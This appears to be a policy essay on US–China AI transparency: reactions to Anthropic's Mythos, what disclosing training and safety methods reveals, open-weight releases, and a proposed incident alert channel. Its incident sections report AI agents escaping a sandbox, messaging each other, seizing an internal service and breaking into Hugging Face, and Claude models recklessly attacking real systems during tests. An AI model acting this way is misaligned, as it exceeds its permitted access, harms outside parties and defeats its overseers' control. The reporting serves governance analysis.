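Chinese readers knew about Mythos before Anthropic published any of this. 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics-industry newspaper, reported that a configuration error had exposed a draft Anthropic blog post. The draft described a new model, code-named Capybara, as the company's most powerful and warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks. By mid-April, the newspaper said, people in the industry were comparing Mythos to a nuclear weapon.

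Anthropic staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24. Before that, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, the company's first such review. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help. Anthropic decided that a general release would help attackers too, and it allowed its chosen partners to use the model only for cybersecurity work.

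IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the project's first members. Some of the benefit would cross borders, because the Linux Foundation supports software that people use worldwide, including in China, but all of these organisations are American.

The US government was interested too, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after Amodei refused to let it use the company's AI without restrictions, and Anthropic was suing. Ten days after the launch, Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic's peace talks* (2026) quoted a source close to the negotiations who said it would be "a gift to China" for the government to go without the new model. By May the National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's electronic spying, was testing Mythos, according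 to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). That month, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) also announced a limited preview, of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders.

*Security Plan for AI Threats* (2026), a product plan from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, repeats results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

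Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, warned at a conference in China in June that without a new response the country would face a second period of "one-way transparency", in which others could see its weaknesses but it could not. Zhou said China needed its own Mythos to find its flaws before anyone else did. *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (马, 2026), which reported the speech in the Chinese-language Global Times, described Glasswing as a project coordinated by the US government to protect key software belonging to the United States and its allies. Anthropic describes it as an effort to help secure the world's software. At the conference, Chinese firms launched an alliance of their own, the "Rock Shield".

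Zhou stood to gain from the alarm because 360 was presenting its own flaw-finding model as the Chinese Mythos. Government reactions are better evidence of whether officials shared the fear, and they took longer to appear.

### What officials said

In early August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials in Beijing saw models such as Mythos as potential offensive weapons. The excerpt in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* adds that they questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for "normal purposes". A longer version on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), reports that Beijing was working on possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, but was not preparing to act against Anthropic immediately.

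This report appeared weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, while the Americans were threatening sanctions over alleged theft of their models. Chinese officials who wanted leverage had a reason to make their anxiety known. The anxiety may still have been real, but anonymous comments before a summit are weak evidence of how strong it was.

On September 13, eleven days before Xi visited the White House, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, followed with an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). Chen opens by calling AI a new arena for rivalry between major powers (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). He then lists six risks, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) summarises.

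Chen lists Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber under the second risk, as landmarks in a "disruptive" change in cyber conflict. Chen writes that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, link them into a path of attack and complete complex hacking tasks, and that this seriously endangers China's critical infrastructure. Under a separate, fourth risk, Chen accuses "relevant countries" of using national security as a pretext to restrict technology and build closed systems. The other risks concern political subversion, espionage, strains on social governance, and war.

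The foreign dangers Chen lists come from people using AI on purpose. They do not include an American laboratory losing control of a model. Part of the cyber warning could apply to criminals, because Chen also complains that AI makes attacks cheaper and easier. A state security minister could be expected to focus on deliberate use, but other parts of the Chinese government do worry about control. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator released a new governance framework that identifies loss of control as a core risk.

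### How much the documents added

None of this shows that Anthropic's safety documents caused the fear. Chen cites no evaluation score and, as Martin points out, does not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The officials in the Bloomberg report talk about what Mythos could do and who could have it, which they could have learned from news coverage without reading the safety documents.

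Beijing had plenty of other ways to learn about the model. The leaked draft had already described its cyber abilities, and Chinese hackers had experience of Claude. According to Axios, Anthropic accused Beijing in November 2025 of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. In September 2026 the company reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. People who have used earlier models this way hardly need a system card to guess what a better one could do.

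The later public release of Fable 5 would also have revealed a good deal, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 (The Hacker News, 2026). Users could measure its general ability, though the filters made its hacking skills harder to gauge. Anyone in Beijing looking for proof that Washington wanted to dominate AI could also have cited a White House spokeswoman, who said in August, according to InternetUA, that the administration was working to widen the gap between America and the rest of the world.

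The documents mainly added precision and credibility. NSFOCUS could tell its customers how many steps Mythos completed and how far it had surpassed Opus 4.6, details that a rumour could not have supplied. But those figures came from a British government test, so withholding Anthropic's own results would have made little difference to what NSFOCUS could report. The chart of Anthropic's accelerating progress is more likely to contain something Beijing could not have learned elsewhere, but no published Chinese reaction from the following months is known to mention it.

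Independent tests let Chinese analysts judge Mythos fairly well, while American analysts have to guess at its Chinese counterpart. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* reports that Zhou said 360's model had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, and put the gap with American models at 20–30%. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes that nobody can verify Zhou's claims without independent tests like those available for American models.

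There is better evidence that the refusal of access caused alarm, though it does not prove that the refusal mattered more than the scores. If Beijing feared only the model's abilities, news of China catching up should have eased that fear. TechNews' *全球 AI 競爭格局重新洗牌？* (2026) summarised a late-June Wall Street Journal story about a new model from Zhipu, which reported that Chinese AI had matched Mythos on some security tasks. Yet weeks later Bloomberg found officials growing more anxious. They may have doubted the Journal's report. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, expected a Chinese model of Mythos's class only by the end of the year, and Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5.

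Governments outside China had also been able to read about Mythos's abilities since April. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that some of them began to doubt whether they could depend on the United States after Washington put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. This suggests that what alarmed them was the possibility of being cut off by someone else.

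Chinese officials had more reason to read the refusal as hostile. The year before, Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, citing American national security. Amodei had also just called the Chinese Communist Party the most powerful threat among authoritarian governments. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, linked the anxiety to a broader suspicion that American AI companies could pass customers' data to the US government or military. A better system card would not remove that suspicion, which a system card could not have caused.

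Still, a security ministry would not have been troubled by being refused a mediocre product. The two causes probably work together, since Beijing learns from the scores that Mythos matters and from the refusal which side it will serve. Chen's examples cannot separate the two causes, because Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber were both unusually good at hacking and both available only to selected users. But the article puts cyber capability and closed technology under different headings, so Chen, at least formally, treats American strength as a threat in its own right.

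The published reactions also show little sign that Anthropic's caution reassured anyone in Beijing. In late August Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, accused the company of catching "the American disease". It described American proposals for control as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. Yet about a month earlier the same account had proposed that China release its own future models in tiers, with access depending on how powerful and risky each one was, an approach much like the one Anthropic had taken with Mythos.

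## What sharing training details and safety methods gives away

An evaluation result can show a rival how strong a model is, but not how to build one. An account of how the developer trained the model, or made it safe, can show both. A rival has more to fear if it learns that it is further behind than it thought, but picking up a useful technique helps it catch up and may reduce that fear. The developer's own government will worry about giving away such techniques even if doing so makes the rival calmer.

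### Compute, data, algorithms and alignment

Training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model, mostly reveals strength. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI safety tests, estimated it for some models as 6 times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data.

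Suppose a developer discloses that it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, training would have taken 10,000 chips about 17 days. This tells a rival something about the developer's resources, but nothing that would improve the rival's own models. The rival learns more if it can also see test scores. If one model matches another's scores with a tenth of the compute, its developer probably has better algorithms or data.

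Sharing training data can make a rival stronger, because anyone who obtains a dataset can train on it. Even a description of the data shows a competitor what is worth collecting. Filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data could also help someone collect that material, because they can recognise it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including the US and China, recommends shared filters of this kind.

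Algorithms are even easier to share, since a new training method may fit in a short paper. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying an idea still takes time and effort, so its originator keeps a head start even after publishing it.

Alignment methods vary the most in what they give away. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the best known, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. RLHF can teach a model to refuse a criminal's request, but it also makes the model a better assistant, and a rival that copies the method gets both benefits. A rival may not need the method if it can train on the model's answers, which is what the American accusations of distillation are about.

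### Four risks of working with a rival

Scientists in rival countries cooperate far more than their governments do. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. Universities and companies have rules for such work, but these tend to cover the partner's identity and export-controlled goods, and few deal with the details of a particular technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) addresses that gap for AI safety by identifying four risks.

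Joint research might make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, which a leading country would dislike if it wanted to keep such gains to itself. It might help the rival in particular, through the results or through the knowledge and equipment the partners share. It might also expose secrets outside AI. For example, two countries estimating how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to their power grids would have to describe those grids to each other. Finally, it might let one side do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both will use.

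Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks in four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute its training took. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations are methods of testing models.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
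|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation between rivals best, but they do not advise against the other two. The ratings are judgments about broad fields, made without weighing the risks against the benefits.

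A common standard for protecting model weights shows why cooperating on protocols carries relatively little risk. Weights are the parameters a model has learned, and anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. Writing the standard would mainly organise existing knowledge, so it would do little to advance AI anywhere, and the negotiators could stick to techniques that both countries already know. Each developer could keep its own security arrangements secret, much as countries have agreed on common standards for cryptography while keeping their own systems private. Neither side would have access to the other's computers, so sabotage would be difficult. Someone could still try to shape the standard to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues think Chinese companies and officials have used some telecommunications standards this way, but they consider it an exception.

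A joint test of models' hacking abilities is riskier in every respect. Testers need techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve the model. Telling language models to "think step by step" considerably raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built this approach into their reasoning models. A good hacking test also gives a target to anyone who wants a better hacking model. Designing the test takes expert knowledge of cyberattacks, and running it jointly may mean letting a rival's staff use the model. Testing whether models produce biased or false content avoids most of these problems, as does building general testing software like the UK government's Inspect.

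The official US–China dialogue could fall on either side of this line. If the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected covers when a developer should test, who should do it and what should happen after a bad result, the two governments will be writing a protocol. If it covers how to measure the hacking skills of a model like Mythos, they will be working in one of the harder areas.

The framework mostly concerns the danger of making a rival stronger. It has no separate rating for what the rival learns about the developer's lead, though that knowledge feeds the fear of dominance. Protocols would probably score well on such a rating too, because two countries can write one without revealing anything about their own models. But that also makes a protocol a weak assurance, since China could help write an excellent standard for guarding model weights and still not know whether any American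 company followed it.

### Publishing the safety methods alone

A country could also publish its safety methods without waiting for a partner. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an online essay, proposes that states publish the code, training procedures and tests others need to reproduce their alignment methods, but keep secret whatever makes their models more capable. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it classifies the method, other countries keep using worse ones, and the risk that one of them loses control of its AI stays the same. If it publishes the method, they become safer and the United States keeps its lead. The essay argues that any lead time given up would be small compared with the reduction in catastrophic risk.

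The plan also includes international inspections and an independent authority to decide what counts as an improvement in alignment. According to the essay, security agencies are unlikely to volunteer, so democratic institutions would have to compel them.

Bostrom had similarly thought that openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals was probably good. But he thought openness about source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities could leave competitors closer together near the end of a race. The winner might then be whoever refused to use any safety method that caused a delay.

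Publishing a safety method may reassure the country that publishes it more than its rival. If Chinese laboratories adopt a good American method, Washington has less reason to fear a Chinese accident. Beijing learns that the method exists, but not whether American companies use it on their most powerful models.

In the early 1960s the United States gave its enemy, the Soviet Union, basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. The second reason may not hold for more advanced locks. If engineers build a lock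 deep into a warhead, they may be unable to explain the lock without describing the warhead, so a government that would share a simple lock could refuse to share a better one.

Some AI safety tools are like the early locks. A program that monitors a model's actions and blocks suspicious ones is separate from the model, so a developer can describe the program without explaining how the model was trained. Attackers might use that description to evade the program, however. RLHF is more like a lock built into the warhead, because it is one of the steps in making the model.

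The essay concedes that RLHF improves both safety and capability. It suggests redacting details of such methods before sharing them, and accepting a small loss of advantage where redaction is impossible. But if steps are missing, other laboratories may be unable to reproduce a method. They would then neither become safer nor be able to check that the method works.

### Can safety be separated from capability?

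How much a country could safely publish depends on how often safety improves without capability improving too. Ren and colleagues investigated this by examining the tests that researchers use to measure safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 general benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, in the way that best captured the differences between the models. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that two rankings are identical, −100% means that one is the reverse of the other, and zero means that they are unrelated. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another.

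| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
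| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could build a bigger model, score higher on the tests at the top of the table and present the higher scores as progress in safety. They see little danger of that with the tests at the bottom, but a strongly negative correlation can reveal as much about a developer's strength as a positive one. If stronger models tend to be more sycophantic, a bad sycophancy score is some evidence of a strong model. Only the tests with correlations near zero come close to meeting the rule from the Bayesian example, that a disclosure should be equally likely whether the developer is strong or modest.

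Later studies of newer models disagree about how closely safety follows capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, reports a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general ability. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long computer tasks, reports that stronger models generally behave more safely.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores models' responses to scenarios involving human rights. Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower on safety than the less capable Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol beat the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 by more than a point on capability but was barely ahead on safety. Someone who saw only those two models' safety scores would have had little idea which developer had the more capable model.

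How a test is scored can matter as much as what it tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, a score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a 71% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A score that counted only the safe records a model recognised had a 16% correlation with MMLU.

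The second score would reveal much less about a model's strength, but it is easy to fake, because a model that labels everything safe gets a perfect score. The low correlation also may not be stable. It was 85% when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models. A developer who wanted to publish a safety score that reveals little about its model's strength would have to recheck the correlation as new models appeared.

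All of these studies compare finished models, so they provide more evidence about what a rival can infer from a score than about what it gains from a method. To measure that gain, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in whether the method was used, then compare their safety and capability.

Sharing an alignment method could help a rival even if the method doesn't change any capability score. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment methods plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because techniques that give fine control over a model's behaviour also help an owner who wants to do harm. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, by contrast, claims that alignment methods do not help anyone win wars or build better products. The 2025 paper recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of the misuse risk, and that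 researchers look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without providing such fine control.

The essay also expresses hope that publishing alignment methods will make AI-enabled authoritarianism less likely. *Position* (2026), a paper on the dual uses of alignment research, warns that censors could use the same methods, although it opposes stopping the research. An army that already had a capable but unreliable model might gain more from a foreign alignment method than from a slightly more capable model.

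The case for publishing is therefore strongest for tools that work outside the model and weakest for methods that shape its behaviour during training. The Singapore Consensus is more cautious than the essay. It calls research on managing AI's risks an area of mutual interest for competing countries, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property".

### Releasing the whole model

An open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, gives away more than any other assurance because anyone can download the model, run it, inspect it and change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, so a rival who downloads one gets something close to the best available.

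An open-weight release can ease the fear of dominance. Other countries can test the model themselves, whereas nobody outside 360 could check its claims about a Chinese Mythos. Those countries can also keep using the model whatever the developer's government decides, which would have addressed the complaint in Beijing about being denied access to Mythos. Bostrom thought openness might make it less likely that a small group would monopolise the benefits of AI. But the release shows only that the developer can build a model at least this good. A suspicious rival will wonder what the developer has kept back, and the weights do not come with the training data or the algorithms.

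Releasing a model for anyone to download mostly deepens a rival's fear of catastrophe. Foreign experts can look for hidden flaws without asking permission, which makes it harder for the developer to exaggerate how safe the model is. But they can't rely on the safeguards they find, because other users can remove them fairly easily. And once thousands of people have copied the model, the developer can't withdraw it the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

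A test of an open-weight model therefore has to measure how dangerous someone could make it. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers retrain a model for harm before releasing it, to see how harmful it becomes. It also recommends filtering the training data carefully, because that is currently the safeguard hardest to remove afterwards. If the retrained model still can't do anything very harmful, the developer has good evidence that releasing the original would not cause a catastrophe, and can share it without giving a rival a powerful weapon. That evidence will be harder to produce as models improve.

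*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which developers release some models openly and restrict others, depending on how safe each has proved and how risky its release would be. The Chinese account Yuyuantantian suggested something similar in July. Tiers could prevent the most dangerous releases while leaving other countries with useful models. But a developer that restricts a model tells its rivals that the model is powerful and that they can't have it. Beijing took much the same message from Mythos.

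## What incident reports reveal, and the proposed US-China alert system

A developer can choose a good moment to publish a system card or release a model's weights, but an incident report comes after something has gone wrong, often when somebody outside the company has already noticed. The developer has to explain how it lost control of its own system, which could drive customers away. The report is easier to believe than a planned disclosure because few companies would invent such a story about themselves.

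A rival government may believe an incident report and still not be reassured. The rival government in the Bayesian example sees a 50% chance that a developer is careful. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a given year and reports 90% of its incidents, while a careless one has a 40% chance and reports 30%.

| What the rival sees | Belief that the developer is careful |
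|---|---|
| No report, and no other way of finding out | 51% |
| An incident that the developer reports | 43% |
| An incident that the developer kept quiet about | 3% |

Reporting an incident makes a developer look worse, because careless developers have many more incidents. A developer that was sure nobody would find out could avoid this by keeping quiet. But if the rival discovered an unreported incident, it would be almost certain that the developer was careless. With these numbers, a developer that cared only about looking careful should report if the chance of exposure is above about one in five.

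An incident also shows what a model can do outside a test. A rival may suspect a developer of inflating its benchmark scores, but when a model breaks into a real company, the victim can confirm it. A report can therefore deepen the rival's fears of both catastrophe and dominance at first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, began with an OpenAI test of its models' hacking skills. In its technical report, OpenAI explains that it had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and ran them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. On July 8 some of the agents got out of that environment. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material to help them solve their test tasks.

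OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents had started leaving each other messages on an internal service meant to supply them with software. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By early July, the agents had taken control of the service and overloaded it. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, the day before the agents reached the internet again.

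Hugging Face found the intruder before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name an owner. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on July 20, after a new alert inside its systems.

All this is poor evidence of control. The evidence of candour is better, though OpenAI's first admission proves little. OpenAI made it on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion publicly and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might soon have identified OpenAI themselves. A week later, Forlini's (2026)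 *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short update.

The later technical report is more persuasive. It discloses that staff let the test continue in June, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering, and OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to early signals. OpenAI also stopped training and running the research model that had done most of the damage. Giving up work on a capable model is a sacrifice, so it is stronger evidence than a promise that OpenAI took the failure seriously.

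The same document shows how capable the models were. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of its machines. They also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

OpenAI's account also revealed details about its unreleased models that weren't needed to establish that the break-in was an accident. In July, OpenAI blamed a mix of models that included "an even more capable pre-release model", as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported. That suggested a stronger product was coming. The technical report instead describes a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, about as large as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol but trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A rival might feel less threatened by a prototype than by a coming product, but it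 would also get a hint about which kind of training makes a model good at hacking. It would also learn that a relative of OpenAI's next model, Astra, had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

Such unreliable agents could somewhat reassure someone in Beijing who feared dominance, although OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team used an open model from China instead, as Roytburg reports.

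### Anthropic's test failures

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

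These models did not have to escape, so the incidents show less about their ability to defeat barriers than OpenAI's did. They reflect worse on the people who set up the tests. Anthropic blamed the mistake in the setup, but it also judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

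In one of them, Claude Mythos 5, the model that Washington had reserved for approved American users, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The restriction was supposed to show that a dangerous model was under safe control. A Chinese official could now question whether the control was safe while still believing that the model was dangerous.

Governments have reacted more clearly to the danger of losing control of AI than to any single incident report. Lim and Kok write that calls for independent safety evaluations and common global standards became more urgent after the Hugging Face break-in. By November, two Chinese ministries had proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, citing the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).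 The article does not connect the proposal to the American incidents. China also had its own reasons to prepare for emergencies, and its 2025 national emergency plan had already placed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent proposed the national-security alert system on September 20, saying Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He did not explain how the system would work. The Americans had kept chip export controls out of the talks, and as of September 21 Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

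Beijing accepted within the week, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the channel. On November 10 Bessent said it would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its models. It is not clear that anyone could use it yet. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

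Bessent's wording puts the responsibility on the country whose model caused the trouble. It leaves open whether Washington would warn Beijing about a model that criminals had stolen, or about one built in a third country.

Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He argues that the two sides could set it up before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Named contacts, agreed incident categories and emergency procedures would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when miscalculation is a particular danger.

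Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees that the system is an easily achievable confidence-building measure. But he doubts that governments will use it effectively, and he expects it to do little to reduce competition because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

Sun is probably right that two rivals can set up a channel without trusting each other. Using it takes more trust, at least when one government has to believe what the other says about its intentions. Harjani's doubt that rivals would use the channel is also easier to support from the record.

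### Calls that nobody answered

After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline also went unanswered in 2001, when an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan Island, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. China left a separate defence line dormant during US House speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon incident of 2023. Even when that line is working, a call requires 48 hours' notice.

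These failures had little to do with the equipment. In 1999 the United States needed to explain an accident, the situation the AI channel is meant for, but the people it needed to reach did not pick up. A government can refuse a call to show its anger, and it would be angriest after an incident serious enough to justify a call.

Elmgren and Koh suggest several ways to make silence less likely. Civilian agencies should run the channel, because military contacts are often among the first to suffer when relations worsen. Officials should use it for routine exchanges, so that they do not speak for the first time in an emergency. It should carry technical facts, and questions of blame should go through other channels. Godek and Elmgren model a related proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, on the two countries' maritime safety consultations. They argue that such talks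 last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. A written notice might also help, since the recipient can read it without agreeing to a conversation.

A channel is also useful only if somebody has something to report. If the victim in July had been a Chinese cloud company, Beijing would from July 11 have been watching a skilled intruder with links to an American company's server, and it could have called Washington to ask about the attack. Even OpenAI did not know until July 20, and an American official would have answered, truthfully, that the US government knew nothing about it, but a government that had ordered the attack would have given the same answer.

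The alert system therefore depends on companies detecting their own accidents and telling their governments quickly. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes formal reports to a government body from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge. Some rules for formal reports already exist. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, New York gives them about 72 hours to report, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. A foreign government deciding whether it is under attack may need the information sooner than that, even if three days is quick enough for a regulator.

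Officials also have to agree on what is worth reporting. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event, such as a malfunction or misuse, that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-documented accident of the year, might not qualify because the company contained it. A lower threshold would produce more notices and give officials practice, but each notice would reveal a little more to the rival about what the sender's models can do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders will create a channel but no working process unless they have agencies that can evaluate models and set such thresholds.

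### What to put in a notice

Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Under that approach, an incident notice would include only what the recipient needs to protect itself and avoid overreacting. Most of OpenAI's technical report, which runs to more than 30 pages, would be unnecessary.

| Field | Why the recipient needs it | What it gives away |
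|---|---|---|
| When the activity began and when the sender noticed | To search its own records | How slow the sender's monitoring is |
| Which of the recipient's systems the model reached | To know where to look for damage | That the model could get in |
| Traces such as account names or addresses | To confirm that both sides mean the same event | A little about the sender's network |
| Whether the sender has contained it | To decide whether to disconnect systems | Whether the sender can stop its model |
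| Whether anyone intended it | To judge whether to retaliate | Very little, but it is hard to verify |
| How certain the sender is, and when it will write again | To avoid acting on early errors | Very little |

The traces are easy to overlook, but in July they let OpenAI and Hugging Face work out that they were probably investigating the same break-in, without needing the name of the model. OpenAI sent Hugging Face some stolen credentials it had found, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage.

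The sender should also state how certain it is, because first accounts are often wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack, the description of its datasets and the role of an outside party. Hugging Face had already said in its July 16 notice that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it was still checking for effects on customers. A government could send a similar notice within hours.

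The sender can leave out the model's name and size, its evaluation scores, the purpose of the test and the method of attack. The method is the hardest to withhold, because if a model got in through an unknown flaw, the recipient's other systems may have the same flaw, and defenders will want to know what it is. But describing an unrepaired flaw also shows others how to exploit it. OpenAI reported the flaws in its internal software service to the manufacturer, JFrog, which could fix them for everyone. Rival governments could do the same and say in the notice only that they had told the manufacturer. But a Chinese agency might not want to wait for an American company to repair the flaw, or believe that the NSA was waiting too.

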